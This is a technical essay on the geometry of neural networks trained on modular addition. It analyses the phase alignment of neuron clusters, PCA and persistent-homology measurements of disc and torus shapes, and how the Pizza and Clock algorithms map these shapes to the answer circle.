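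Another assumption is that the simple neuron's two waves both have height 1. If the wave in b were taller by the same proportion in every neuron, the rank would still be 2, but the cloud would be an annulus. With heights of 1 and 1.1, its inner radius would be 0.1 and its outer radius 2.1.

### The exclusion of the Clock

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues remark that the Clock cannot occur under the theorem's hypotheses. This is true, but it follows from the assumption of simple neurons, not from anything about phases. The Clock's coordinates, cos(u + v) and sin(u + v), are uncorrelated over all input pairs with every wave in a alone and every wave in b alone, so no weighted sum of such waves can even approximate them.

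The exclusion is secure for MLP-Add, MLP-Concat and Attention 0.0, because these networks cannot multiply the two inputs together before the first ReLU. For Attention 1.0, it depends on how well the simple neuron fits real neurons. McCracken and colleagues found a good fit in the first layer of such transformers, but Attention 1.0 also has some neurons with an extra wave in a + b. The theorem therefore can't settle whether a learned-attention network contains a Clock, and measurements are needed.

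### Between the disc and the torus

The theorem has two outcomes, while the phases of a trained neuron may differ by any amount. A short calculation, which Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not make, fills in what lies between. Write Δ = φL − φR for the difference of a neuron's phases and ψ for their mean. The preactivation then splits into two parts:

cos(Δ/2) [cos(u + ψ) + cos(v + ψ)] − sin(Δ/2) [sin(u + ψ) − sin(v + ψ)].

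The first bracket depends on the inputs only through the sum E(a) + E(b), so it belongs to the disc. The second depends only on the difference E(a) − E(b), so it belongs to the two extra dimensions of the torus. Over all input pairs, the brackets have equal variance and are uncorrelated. The neuron therefore puts a fraction sin²(Δ/2) of its variance into the extra dimensions. If all the neurons' waves have the same height, the fraction for the whole cluster is the average

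q = E[sin²(Δ/2)].

Principal component analysis (PCA) can measure this fraction in a trained network. It finds the perpendicular directions along which a cloud varies most, in descending order, and gives the share of the variance along each. If ψ is uniform and independent of Δ, and positive and negative values of Δ balance, PCA finds two components with a share of (1 − q)/2 each and two with q/2 each. The balance matters because PCA cannot distinguish a fixed offset, such as the 90° above, from an ordinary disc.

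With n = 59 and the inputs relabelled so that the frequency is 1, one step around the circle is 6.1°. If Δ has the same size in every neuron, with either sign equally common, the shares are as follows:

| Size of Δ | Each of the first two components | Each of the next two |
|---|---|---|
| 0° | 50% | 0% |
| 6.1° (one step) | 49.9% | 0.1% |
| 12.2° (two steps) | 49.4% | 0.6% |
| 45° | 42.7% | 7.3% |
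| 90° | 25% | 25% |

If Δ is uniform over the full circle, q is again 1/2 and the four components have 25% each.

These shares are averages, so they don't determine how Δ is distributed. The four components are equal if Δ is uniformly distributed, but also if Δ is +90° in half the cluster's neurons and −90° in the rest. A q of 1% could mean that the phases differ by about 0.2 radians (11.5°) in every neuron, or that they are equal in 99% of neurons and opposite in the other 1%.

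In the noiseless model, the cloud is a torus whenever Δ varies at all from neuron to neuron. A small q only flattens it. At q = 1%, the torus is about a tenth as thick in the extra dimensions as it is wide in the dimensions of the disc. It looks like two sheets over the disc, one for (a, b) and one for (b, a), that meet along the rim, where a = b. The sheets are farthest apart above the centre, where the gap is about four times the distance between neighbouring inputs, while the disc's diameter is about 37 times that distance.

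Such a cluster is then a disc at a coarse scale, where its two sheets merge, and a torus at a fine scale, as long as noise does not fill the gap between them. The theorem's sharp distinction concerns rank, but in a trained network rank alone is weak evidence of shape, because small irregularities can give even a near-perfect disc some variance in every direction.

### Principal components of trained clusters

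Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran PCA on one first-layer cluster from each architecture. For Attention 0.0 and Attention 1.0, they used the trained networks that Zhong and colleagues had published as examples of the Pizza and the Clock. In the MLP-Concat cluster, the first four components each explained about 25% of the variance, as the torus requires. In the other three clusters, the first two components together explained more than 99%.

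With 99% in two components, the calculation above leaves at most 1% for q. The root-mean-square size of Δ is therefore about 0.2 radians or less, roughly two steps of the 59-step circle, provided no neuron's Δ is far from the rest. This limits only the spread of Δ around its usual value. The usual value itself must be close to zero, because these clusters respond most strongly along the diagonal a = b.

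A perfect Clock would also put all of its variance into two components, so the percentage alone cannot rule out the Clock, but the plots can. A Clock would appear as 59 points on a circle, while the cluster from the supposed Clock network forms a filled disc, nearly identical to the one from the Pizza network. The remaining 1% of the variance also limits how much of a Clock the cluster could contain. If all of it came from waves in a + b, these waves would have a root-mean-square height of about 14% of the ordinary ones.

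This is better evidence against a first-layer Clock than the theorem is, since PCA does not assume simple neurons, but it covers only one cluster per architecture. According to the Paper Notes summary, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues go further in the ICLR version by comparing first-layer clusters with ideal shapes, using a score called centred kernel alignment (CKA). CKA computes the similarity of every two points within each cloud, then measures how closely the two clouds' similarities match. It is 1 for clouds that match after rotation and uniform scaling, and 0 for clouds with nothing in common.

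| Network | Disc | Torus | Circle (Clock) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP-Add | 0.998 | 0.706 | about 0 |
| Attention 0.0 | 0.988 | 0.699 | about 0 |
| Attention 1.0 | 0.974 | 0.689 | 0.012 |
| MLP-Concat | 0.707 | 0.994 | about 0 |

These figures are second-hand, but they agree with a calculation. In its usual linear form, CKA gives exactly 1/√2, or about 0.707, for a perfect disc against a perfect torus. The table lists 0.707 for MLP-Concat against the disc and 0.706 for MLP-Add against the torus. Any disc scores about 0.7 against a torus, so this score does not mean that a disc-like cluster is also fairly torus-like.

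If unequal phases were the reason Attention 1.0 falls short of a perfect disc, the missing similarity would reappear in the torus column. Its disc score of 0.974 would then imply a q of about 19% and a torus score of about 0.85. The reported torus score is 0.689, which is 0.974 × 0.707, as expected if the irregular part were also unrelated to the torus. So most of the irregular part must come from other sources, such as waves of other frequencies or waves in a + b. The score of 0.012 against the circle suggests that waves in a + b are present but weak.

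### Why the phases align

MLP-Add adds the two embeddings first, so each neuron applies the same weights to a and b. Its response to a is therefore the same function as its response to b, and alignment is exact (Δ = 0) whatever the network learns.

The symmetry of addition (a + b = b + a) implies that φL and φR have the same distribution, but not that they are equal. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues offer this symmetry as a more general explanation, arguing that one might expect the phases to be equal or at least to have the same distribution. But a network can treat a and b alike overall even if its individual neurons do not, because a neuron with phases of 20° and 80° can be balanced by another with 80° and 20°. This happens in MLP-Concat, which learns the same symmetric task from a shared embedding table but whose cluster is still a torus.

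Research on training supports the same conclusion. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers two-layer networks with separate input weights for a and b, much like MLP-Concat without the embedding table. In one experiment, the researchers trained 1,024 neurons on all pairs of numbers modulo 15. Each neuron settled on a single frequency, and across neurons the two input phases were uniformly distributed and independent of each other.

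The same networks did develop phase alignment in the sense used by He and colleagues, which is that the phase of a neuron's output weights, φout, equals φL + φR. In their theory, early training increases a quantity they call energy. For a neuron with a single frequency, the energy is proportional to cos(φL + φR − φout). Adding 10° to φL and subtracting 10° from φR leaves the energy unchanged. Training therefore moves the output phase towards the sum of the input phases, but it does not drive Δ towards zero. The initial weights are random and independent, so nothing makes the input phases end up equal.

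For commutative groups, where the order of the inputs doesn't matter, He and colleagues then give both inputs the same weights, a choice they describe as natural. This makes the two phases equal by assumption. Their proof that phases spread uniformly across neurons assumes these shared weights, so the evidence that φL and φR are independent under separate weights comes from their experiments.

The earlier paper *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) covers a network that adds the embeddings first, as MLP-Add does. With 512 ReLU neurons and n = 23 (written p in that paper), the phases within each frequency were spread almost evenly around the circle, and the neurons had nearly identical wave heights. These are two of the assumptions behind the formula for q, so it should work well for networks of this kind.

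The theory has limits. The proofs in the paper on group composition assume a network that uses squaring instead of the ReLU, trains on every input pair and has small outputs. Memana (2026), in *A Counterexample to Fourier Alignment in Single-Neuron Modular Addition*, showed that training a network with one neuron need not give that neuron a single frequency. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, study two-layer networks, as He and colleagues do, but derive the Fourier structure differently. They describe the main interactions during training as shifts around the cycle of numbers, which the Fourier transform separates into nearly independent dynamics for each frequency.

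None of this directly explains why the phases are nearly equal in the two transformers, where nothing forces them to be. Their wiring is a plausible reason. In Attention 0.0, the output of constant attention alone would give a Δ of zero, as in MLP-Add. But the connection around the attention layer adds one of the embeddings, say b's, a second time. Each neuron's preactivation then contains an extra wave in b, which can shift φR away from φL.

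The size of the shift depends on the strength of the extra wave. If the wave that arrives through attention is at least five times as tall as the extra wave, the shift can't exceed 11.5°, which is about the 0.2 radians that the PCA result allows. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues observe, but don't derive, that unequal phases are harder to learn for Attention 0.0 than for Attention 1.0. Learned attention has more freedom because one head can draw mainly on a while another draws mainly on b, so the two inputs can pass through different linear maps before they reach the neurons.

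A simple experiment could test this explanation. Training Attention 0.0 without the connection around the attention layer should make Δ fall to exactly zero. Strengthening that connection instead should let the phases drift apart, and the disc could begin to open into a torus.

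## Measuring the shape from recorded activations

The theorem derives a cluster's shape from its phases, so it applies only to the extent that the simple formula fits the neurons. Persistent homology requires no assumptions about the neurons. It uses only the distances between points in the recorded cloud to list the cloud's holes and the range of scales at which each one exists. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues convert these lists into Betti numbers for every hidden layer and the logits.

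### From points to holes

The usual way to build a shape from a cloud of points is the Vietoris–Rips construction, which joins every two points that lie at most a chosen distance ε apart. It fills in a triangle wherever three points are all joined to one another, a solid tetrahedron wherever four are, and so on for larger sets. The points, edges, triangles and their higher-dimensional counterparts are called simplices. Linear algebra then gives an exact count of the shape's pieces, loops and voids.

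No single ε is right for every cloud. If ε is too small, the points stay separate, and if it is too large, they merge into one solid lump. Persistent homology therefore increases ε from zero and records the values at which each hole appears and fills in. *HOLE* (Athreya and Rosen, 2025) describes two standard ways to draw the result. A barcode has one horizontal bar per hole, running from the first value to the second, and the bar's length is the hole's persistence. A persistence diagram plots the same two values as the coordinates of a point.

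Twelve evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 1 show the whole process. Two points k steps apart are separated by a distance of 2 sin(15° × k), so there are only six distances at which anything changes:

| ε reaches | Joins points separated by | β₀ (pieces) | β₁ (loops) | β₂ (voids) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 12 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.52 | 30° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.00 | 60° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 1.41 | 90° | 1 | 1 | 0 |
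| 1.73 | 120° | 1 | 0 | 3 |
| 1.93 | 150° | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2.00 | 180° | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The loop appears at 2 sin 15° = 0.52, when the ring closes. At 1.00 and 1.41, triangles fill in along the ring and thicken it into a band, but none of them covers the centre. At √3 = 1.73, points 120° apart are joined, and an equilateral triangle covers the hole.

The three voids appear at 1.73 because four equilateral triangles form at the same moment. Any one of them would fill the loop. The other three span the same hole, and each closes off a void. All three voids fill in at 1.93. Short bars can therefore appear even when the data have no noise.

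With more points on the circle, the loop appears sooner but still disappears near √3, because covering the centre takes three points about 120° apart. For the 59 points of a perfect Clock, the bar runs from 0.11 to 1.75.

### Choosing which bars count

To get Betti numbers from a barcode, a researcher has to decide which bars are long enough to count. In the twelve-point example, the loop's bar has length 1.21 and the three void bars have length 0.20. Of the twelve bars for pieces, eleven have length 0.52 and one never ends. A threshold of 0.6 gives Betti numbers (1, 1, 0), which are correct for a circle. A threshold of 0.1 gives (12, 1, 3), and a threshold of 1.3 gives (1, 0, 0), the Betti numbers of a disc.

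*Uncertainty of Network Topology with Applications to Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Yeh and Yang, 2025) defines an alternative called the persistent Betti number, which counts the holes present at one chosen scale that still exist at a later one. For the twelve points, the scales 0.6 and 1.5 give (1, 1, 0). The analyst still has to make a choice, but of two scales instead of one length.

A fixed threshold is also hard to apply to clusters of different sizes. If the phases are evenly spread and all the waves have height 1, a cluster of m neurons contains the Pizza disc magnified by √(m/2). The bars of a 400-neuron cluster are therefore twice as long as those of a 100-neuron cluster of the same shape. Dividing each bar's end by its start gives a ratio that magnification doesn't change. The original Ripser program, a widely used tool for computing barcodes, has an option to show only bars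 above a chosen ratio (Ubuntu manual page, 2022).

For modular addition, however, the ratio would be a bad choice. With n = 59, the 1,770 distinct points of a perfect Pizza disc lie on 30 concentric rings of 59 points each. The innermost ring has a radius of only 0.053, in a disc of radius 2. Its points join into a loop at a scale of 0.0057, and the loop fills in at 0.093, before any other ring connects to it. The ratio is 16.4, the same as for the Clock's circle, because the ring is a small copy of that circle. The lengths are 0.09 for the ring and 1.64 for the Clock, so a threshold on length, relative to the overall size of the cloud, can easily separate them.

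### How small holes disappear

The loop in an annulus with inner radius r fills in at a scale near √3 r, whatever the outer radius, because three points spaced 120° apart on the inner edge are √3 r from one another. The loop appears once the gaps between the points around the hole have closed, so its bar starts at roughly the spacing s of those points. The bar therefore disappears when r falls to about 0.58 s, where √3 r equals s.

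In the Pizza disc with n = 59, changing one input by one step moves the point by 0.106. If the points around a hole are about that far apart, a hole of radius 0.5 would have a bar from 0.11 to 0.87, which is easy to see. A hole of radius 0.1 would have a bar from 0.11 to 0.17, which is shorter than the bar that the innermost ring produces in a perfect disc. Any length threshold low enough to count this hole would therefore also count a loop in the perfect disc.

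Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues encountered this problem at the logits, where they expected an annulus but measured a disc in some networks. In every case they checked by hand, the cloud had a hole too small for persistent homology to find. They do not state how many cases they checked, so it is unclear how many of the unchecked discs are real.

Betti numbers of (1, 0, 0) are weak evidence for a disc. They show only that no loop or void passed the threshold, which is also true of a line segment, a solid ball or a blob of noise. A torus is a much safer finding because it requires two long-lived loops and a void. In a perfect torus with n = 59, both loops appear at 0.11 and disappear at 1.75, while no loop in a perfect disc lasts longer than 0.09.

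### The settings used for modular addition

Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues ran Ripser on all 59² = 3,481 points of each cluster, with what they call a k-nearest-neighbour hyperparameter of 250. Their preprint doesn't say what this number controls, which distance measure they used, what threshold they set for counting a bar, or whether they rescaled the point clouds.

The number does not match any option in Ripser itself. The paper cites Ripser.py, the Python version, which is part of the open-source topology collection scikit-tda. The parameter list for scikit-tda's *ripser.ripser* has no setting for nearest neighbours, and neither does the manual page for the original program. Another version, giotto-ai's *gph.ripser_parallel function*, lets users choose how the software searches for neighbours, but not how many to keep.

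The 250 therefore probably describes a step before Ripser. They may have kept only the distances from each point to its 250 nearest neighbours, since Ripser.py accepts a distance matrix with missing entries. They might have done this to make the computation smaller, because it would cut the number of pairs of points from about 6.1 million to at most 870,000. The full cloud also has about 7 billion triangles and 6 trillion tetrahedra, and the software has to consider the tetrahedra to find out which voids fill in. scikit-tda's *Ripser demonstration* warns that computing anything beyond loops is very slow, and by default the software doesn't look for voids.

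Keeping only each point's 250 nearest neighbours would change the barcodes. On a perfect Clock's circle, 59 input pairs share each position, so the 250 nearest neighbours of any point all lie within two steps of it. No triangle could then cross the circle to fill in the loop, so the loop's bar would never end. A hole would count as small if a point's 250 nearest neighbours reached across it.

They may instead have used the neighbours to measure distance along the shape, following the shortest path from neighbour to neighbour. The loop of a unit circle would then fill in at a distance of 2.09, a third of its circumference, instead of 1.73.

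The same setting of 250 neighbours may also work differently in different architectures. On a Pizza disc, the 3,481 points occupy only 1,770 positions. The duplicates create no holes, because they join at distance zero, but they reduce the number of distinct positions that 250 neighbours cover to about 125. On MLP-Concat's torus, where all the points are distinct, 250 neighbours cover 250 positions. This difference is unlikely to make a torus look like a disc, but it could affect whether a small hole appears.

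Researchers also differ on whether to record activations before or after the nonlinearity. Athreya and Rosen record them after, because preactivations are only weighted sums of the previous layer's outputs and therefore carry less information about the boundaries between classes. For a first-layer cluster, the fact that preactivations are only weighted sums is a reason to prefer them, since the aim is to find the shape that reaches the neurons before the ReLU changes it.

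### Different shapes with the same Betti numbers

A circle, an annulus and a Möbius strip (a band with a half twist) all have the same Betti numbers. The unordered pairs of points on a circle form a Möbius strip. If a network represented (a, b) and (b, a) identically but kept all other pairs distinct, its cloud could therefore be a Möbius strip, which Betti numbers alone would not distinguish from a circle.

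The arithmetic used to count the holes can also matter. By default, Ripser.py counts modulo 2, so that 1 + 1 = 0 and the direction of an edge makes no difference. This hides the difference between a torus and a Klein bottle. Joining each pair of opposite edges of a square gives a torus, while flipping one edge before joining it gives a Klein bottle. Repeating the count modulo 3, which takes a change to one setting, separates the two:

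| Shape | Betti numbers modulo 2 | Betti numbers modulo 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Circle, annulus or Möbius strip | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) |
| Torus | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 2, 1) |
| Klein bottle | (1, 2, 1) | (1, 1, 0) |

Counting holes only modulo 3 gives the same result for a Klein bottle as for a circle, so a point cloud of unknown shape needs a count modulo 2 as well. For first-layer clusters of simple neurons, the formula already rules out a Klein bottle.

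A more serious limitation is that Betti numbers don't show where each input lies. A cluster that arranged its inputs around a circle by a − b would have the same barcode as a Clock, which arranges them by a + b, even though a − b doesn't determine the answer. Randomly swapping the input labels wouldn't change the barcode either.

Circular coordinates address this by giving every point an angle around a chosen loop. De Silva, Morozov and Vejdemo-Johansson describe the method in *Persistent Cohomology and Circular Coordinates* (2009). They choose a loop with a long bar and a scale at which the loop exists. They then compute a cocycle, which gives each directed edge a number so that the numbers sum to zero around every filled triangle but not around the loop.

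In the twelve-point example at ε = 0.52, one cocycle assigns 1 to the edge from point 11 to point 0 and 0 to every other edge, so the total around the loop is 1. The next step spreads this turn over all the edges by minimizing the sum of the squared edge values while keeping the total at 1. Each edge then has the value 1/12, and point k has the coordinate k/12 of a turn, which is its correct position on the clock face.

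The software finds the cocycle modulo a prime, so the method has to convert it to whole numbers first. This conversion works only if the cocycle's class comes from a class with whole-number values, as explained in *Circular Coordinates for Density-Robust Analysis* (2023). *Sparse Circular Coordinates via Principal Z-Bundles* (2018) reduces the computation by using a few landmark points. One example used 50 landmarks, 5% of the data, and took less than half a second. Loops with short bars, which arise from the way the data were sampled, do not give useful coordinates, according to the same paper.

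In a modular-addition network, the coordinate would show whether a loop at the logits encodes the answer. If it does, the coordinate of (a, b) after remapping should equal (a + b)/n of a turn, apart from a fixed offset and a possible reversal of direction. If the coordinate follows a − b, the loop encodes the difference instead. A torus has two loops and therefore two coordinates, but these need not be a and b. The software could equally well return a and a + b.

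### Noise and significance

Moving the points of a cloud slightly cannot change its long bars much. *Latent Space Topology Evolution in Multilayer Perceptrons* (Paluzo-Hidalgo, 2025) reviews the stability theorem that guarantees this. If no point moves by more than δ, no distance changes by more than 2δ, so each end of a bar shifts by at most 2δ. A bar longer than 4δ therefore cannot disappear. If the points in the twelve-point example move by up to 0.1, the loop's bar, which is 1.21 long, stays at least 0.81 long.

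The guarantee helps little when noise affects many dimensions. Damrich, Berens and Kobak (2023), in *Persistent Homology for High-dimensional Data Based on Spectral Methods*, placed a circle of radius 1 in a 50-dimensional space and added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.25 to every coordinate. This moves a typical point by about 1.8, more than the circle's radius. Persistent homology with ordinary distances could no longer distinguish the true loop from the spurious ones.

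The noise adds about 2 × 50 × 0.25² = 6.25 to every squared distance. Two points that started in the same place end up about 2.5 apart, and two that started √3 apart end up about 3.04 apart. The loop's bar shrinks to roughly the interval from 2.5 to 3.04, while individual distances vary randomly by about 0.25 in either direction.

This problem should affect neuron clusters less. In the example of Damrich and colleagues, the circle occupies two coordinates and the other 48 contain only noise. In a cluster, every neuron carries part of the shape, so adding neurons enlarges the shape as fast as it adds noise. On the scale of the Pizza disc, noise of variance σ² in each neuron adds about 4σ² to every squared distance, however many neurons there are.

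Even so, a little noise can hide a small hole. If 1% of each neuron's variance were independent noise, two points at the same position would end up about 0.2 apart. The bar for a hole of radius 0.1 would then run only from about 0.23 to 0.26.

Damrich and colleagues recommend replacing ordinary distances with distances based on random walks along the edges of a graph that joins each point to its nearest neighbours. Even when noise makes all distances similar, a point's nearest neighbours still carry information about the underlying shape. One of these distances, effective resistance, is based on the average number of steps a walk takes to get from one point to another and back, with a correction for purely local effects. Another, diffusion distance, compares where two walks, one starting from each point, are likely to be after a fixed number of steps.

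Both distances depend on every route between two points, so a few wrong edges change them little. Shortest-path distance is more fragile, because one edge across a circle can create a shortcut. Damrich and colleagues tested this with 1,000 points from a noisy circle, each joined to its 15 nearest neighbours. Adding ten random edges badly distorted the shortest paths but not the effective resistances. They also used effective resistance to recover the loop in the 50-dimensional example. However, the resulting bars are no longer in the units of the original space, so the √3 r rule no longer gives a loop's inner radius from the point where its bar ends.

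Noise also makes it harder to choose a threshold. A significance test could set one by comparing each bar with bars from clouds that have no hole. For a cluster, a researcher could repeatedly sample the same number of points from a perfect disc, add the measured amount of noise, and record the longest loop bar each time. Only loops whose bars are longer than 95% of these would count. The preprint by Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues reports no such test for its barcodes. Yeh and Yang do base a significance test on persistence diagrams, but they use it to detect inputs unlike the training data.

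Tang, García-Redondo and colleagues (2026), in *Topological Signatures of Grokking*, reported the length of the longest loop bar and the total length of all loop bars, which avoids the need for a threshold. They studied grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later learns to answer new ones. They also used Ripser on modular addition, but their clouds contained one embedding vector for each number instead of a cluster's preactivations. They centred and normalised each cloud before measuring it.

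In transformers trained with n = 197, the longest bar grew from about 0.08 to between 0.20 and 0.25 as the networks began to generalise, and the total length of all bars grew from about 20 to between 30 and 50. A total of 20 from bars no longer than 0.08 means that the cloud had at least 250 loops before the network had learned the task. Even afterwards, the longest bar made up less than 1% of the total, so any Betti number would have depended heavily on the threshold. One likely reason is that the embeddings contain all of a network's frequencies, whereas a cluster contains mainly one.

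Tang and colleagues also ran a control in which they randomly permuted some of the training labels. When they permuted 20% or more, the transformer did not generalise within 60,000 training steps, and the change in the bars did not occur. This is good evidence that the loops reflect what the network learned about addition and not just how long it trained, though it does not show which individual bars are real.

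### What principal components add and hide

PCA gives information that Betti numbers don't. The share of variance each component explains helps distinguish a flat disc from a ball, and a plot shows the width and inner radius of an annulus. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues colour each point by its answer, so their plots also show how the inputs are arranged.

A plot of two components can be misleading, though. On a perfect torus, the first four components have equal variance, so the software's choice of the first two is arbitrary. One possible choice gives exactly the Pizza disc, and another gives a circle of 59 points. The percentages of variance have to accompany the plot, because each component's 25% share shows that the plot omits half the variance. Even a large percentage doesn't rule out a torus, since a flattened one can have 99% of its variance in two components.

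PCA can also make a simple shape look complicated. Suppose a cluster has the coordinates cos t, sin t, cos 2t, sin 2t, cos 3t and sin 3t. The angle t determines every point, so the cloud is a closed curve, but PCA finds six equally important components. Persistent homology, given enough points, finds a single loop. A ReLU can produce this kind of curve because it creates waves at multiples of the original frequency.

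The two methods also work well together. Running PCA first and keeping only the leading components removes the noise in the rest, but the researcher must keep enough components to preserve the shape. Damrich and colleagues object to a related method, normalised PCA, because it requires the true number of dimensions, which is rarely known for real data. For first-layer clusters of simple neurons, the theorem shows that four components are enough for both the disc and the torus. With 100 neurons and 1% noise, keeping four components would reduce the distance that noise adds between points that would otherwise coincide from 0.2 to about 0.04, making a hole of radius 0.1 much easier to find. The theorem does not apply to later layers, so the researcher has to estimate the number of components from the data.

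## How the shape changes on the way to the answer

To get from the torus or disc of the first layer to the circle of answers, the network has to bring together all the pairs that share an answer and keep pairs with different answers apart. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues hypothesise that all four architectures approximate the same map from the torus to the circle and differ only in the intermediate shapes.

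### The map from the torus to the circle

With u and v for the angles of a and b, a point on the torus has the coordinates (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) = (cos u, sin u, cos v, sin v). The map is

(x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) ↦ (x₁x₃ − x₂x₄, x₁x₄ + x₂x₃).

The result is (cos(u + v), sin(u + v)), by the formulas for the cosine and sine of a sum. For example, 5 and 9 on the twelve-hour face together have the coordinates (−0.87, 0.5, 0, −1). The map sends them to (0.5, 0.87), the point at 60°, which is the position of 2. All the pairs with the same answer form a closed curve on the torus, and the map collapses each curve to a single point.

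*Attacking the Representation Manifold* (2026) uses this map to predict which small changes to the embeddings will make a network answer wrongly. It splits each change into a part that moves an input around its circle and a part that alters the circle's size. Only the first part changes u + v. The paper predicts that efficient attacks target the Fourier features the network uses, and reports experiments that confirm this. The result supports the map as a description of how answers depend on inputs, but it does not identify the shapes between input and answer.

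### The centre of the disc

The map from the torus is continuous, so a small change in the inputs produces a small change in the output. The disc has no such map. To see why, treat the point (x, y) as the complex number x + iy, so that e^{it} is the point at angle t on the unit circle. The disc then holds

z = e^{iu} + e^{iv} = 2 cos((u − v)/2) e^{i(u+v)/2}.

Squaring z doubles its angle and removes the sign of the cosine, so z²/|z|² equals e^{i(u+v)}, the correct point on the circle of answers, wherever z is not zero. But z is zero for opposite inputs, whatever their sum, so input pairs with every possible answer are mapped to the centre.

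It follows that no continuous function on the whole disc can return the sum, though Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not draw this conclusion. Near the centre, points that are very close together but in different directions can need very different outputs. Allowing some error does not help. One trip around the rim takes the answer twice around its circle, and a continuous function on the disc would have to shrink that double loop to a point without leaving the circle, which is impossible. Any continuous function from the disc to the circle must therefore give the exact opposite of the right answer somewhere on the rim.

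A network can avoid this because its scores can have any size. The function z²/|z| is continuous, has the right direction, and goes to zero at the centre. The Pizza algorithm uses this solution, which is why its logits contain the factor |cos((u − v)/2)|.

The network also only needs to be right at the recorded inputs. With n = 59, no pair lands exactly on the centre, and the innermost ring of points has a radius of 2 sin(π/118), or about 0.053. In principle, a network could move this ring out to a full-sized circle and leave the centre empty, but its function would then have to be about 38 times as steep at the ring as at the rim. Weight decay discourages the large weights this requires.

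### What one ReLU layer makes of each shape

The simple neuron model shows how much a single ReLU layer can achieve. In the model, a neuron's output weight for the candidate answer c is proportional to cos(w + φL + φR), where w is the angle of c. Adding up a large cluster amounts to averaging over the phases. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues do not carry out this average, but it has a simple form in both of their cases:

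- Equal phases, spread evenly around the circle: 0.212 |cos((u − v)/2)| cos(u + v − w)
- Independent phases, each spread evenly: 0.135 cos(u + v − w)

The expression for equal phases is the Pizza's score, and the one for independent phases is the Clock's. Equal phases leave the factor |z| in every preactivation, so the cluster responds weakly to opposite inputs. With independent phases, a shift in u has the same effect as a shift in every φL. This leaves an even spread of phases unchanged, so the cluster responds equally strongly to every input pair. The average strength over all pairs is 0.135 in both cases.

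MLP-Concat can therefore produce the logits of a Clock even though its first layer contains only a torus. This agrees with the plots of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, in which MLP-Concat's logits are close to a circle and those of the other architectures form an annulus. They call MLP-Concat more efficient because the torus already has the holes required for the answer. In one-layer networks, all four architectures have a single ReLU layer, so MLP-Concat's advantage is a more even signal rather than fewer steps.

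The pure Pizza formula makes the annulus almost a disc, with an inner radius only 2.7% of the outer one. Trained networks seem to come closer to a circle. According to the Paper Notes summary, the ICLR version of Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues' paper reports that MLP-Concat's logits have a CKA of 0.986 with a perfect circle, and those of the other three architectures have between 0.926 and 0.941. The pure Pizza formula would score 8/π², or 0.81. If these second-hand figures are right, the signal's strength varies from pair to pair by at most 28% of its mean, compared with 48% in the formula, so the hole is probably wider too.

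An additional circle in the embeddings could account for part of the difference. In their Pizza network, Zhong and colleagues found that each main circle had an accompanying one of twice the frequency. Doubling the frequency doubles u and v, so the vector sum is 2 cos(u − v) times (cos(u + v), sin(u + v)). This sum points at the answer for the original frequency, or directly away from it, without a ReLU. With a minus sign, it contributes −cos(u − v) cos(u + v − w), which is strongest for exactly the pairs on which the main circle works worst. Zhong and colleagues concluded that the accompanying circles play little part in the final predictions, because they reach only 16.7% accuracy on their own. But that accuracy could understate their value as a correction to the main circles.

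### How clusters cover each other's weak pairs

Even a perfect circle at the logits can't reliably pick out the right answer if it has only one frequency. With n = 59, the nearest wrong answers lie 6.1° from the right one and score cos(6.1°), only 0.6% below the maximum, so even slight noise could rank one of them first. Other frequencies separate these neighbours, because numbers that are adjacent on one circle are usually far apart on another.

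The three main circles in Zhong and colleagues' Pizza network have frequencies 17, 3 and 44. If all three contribute at full strength, the right answer scores 3 and the second-highest-scoring answer, which is 20 away from it, scores 1.94, a difference of 1.06.

For networks with a disc, additional frequencies have a second use. Each has its own weak pairs, which depend on the difference between a and b. The table shows the strength |cos((u − v)/2)| at the differences where each circle is weakest:

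| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 |

At every difference, at least one of the three circles has a strength that is not near zero, but the total strength is low at some differences. At a difference of 26, the strengths add up to only 0.90 out of a possible 3, and the margin between the right answer and the highest-scoring wrong one falls from 1.06 to 0.07.

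Zhong and colleagues tested how much each circle contributed by deleting the rest of the embedding. With one circle, the Pizza network answered 32.8% of pairs correctly, and its accuracy dropped to zero at particular differences between a and b. With three circles, it answered 91.4% correctly. Elsewhere they give 99.7% for what appear to be the same three circles, without explaining the discrepancy. With all six circles, including the accompanying ones, accuracy was 100%.

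Their Clock network reached 100% accuracy with three circles, and its accuracy did not depend on the difference between a and b. This is hard to reconcile with the claim that both networks follow the same route, because Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues found a disc in the first layer of that same published network. One possible explanation is that a standard transformer also passes attention's output directly to the logits, bypassing the MLP. Products of a and b computed by attention could reach the answer that way without changing the first-layer cluster much.

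### Approximate cosets

McCracken and colleagues describe the combination of frequencies as an approximate version of the Chinese Remainder Theorem. In the exact theorem, if n is a product of factors, no two of which share a divisor greater than 1, a number's remainders after division by those factors determine its value modulo n. For instance, 12 = 3 × 4, and 5 + 9 leaves a remainder of 2 after division by either 3 or 4. From 0 to 11, the numbers that leave 2 after division by 3 are 2, 5, 8 and 11, and those that leave 2 after division by 4 are 2, 6 and 10. The only number in both lists is 2, so 5 + 9 equals 2 modulo 12.

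Sets like these are cosets, and a wave can peak on every member of one. With n = 12, a wave of frequency 4 repeats every three numbers, so it can peak on 2, 5, 8 and 11. With a prime such as 59, no wave repeats before it has gone through all the numbers, and the theorem can't be used to split up the problem.

McCracken and colleagues therefore relax the definition. Let d be the modular inverse of f, the step size from the remapping procedure. An approximate coset around c is the set

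{c − k₁d, …, c − d, c, c + d, …, c + k₂d}.

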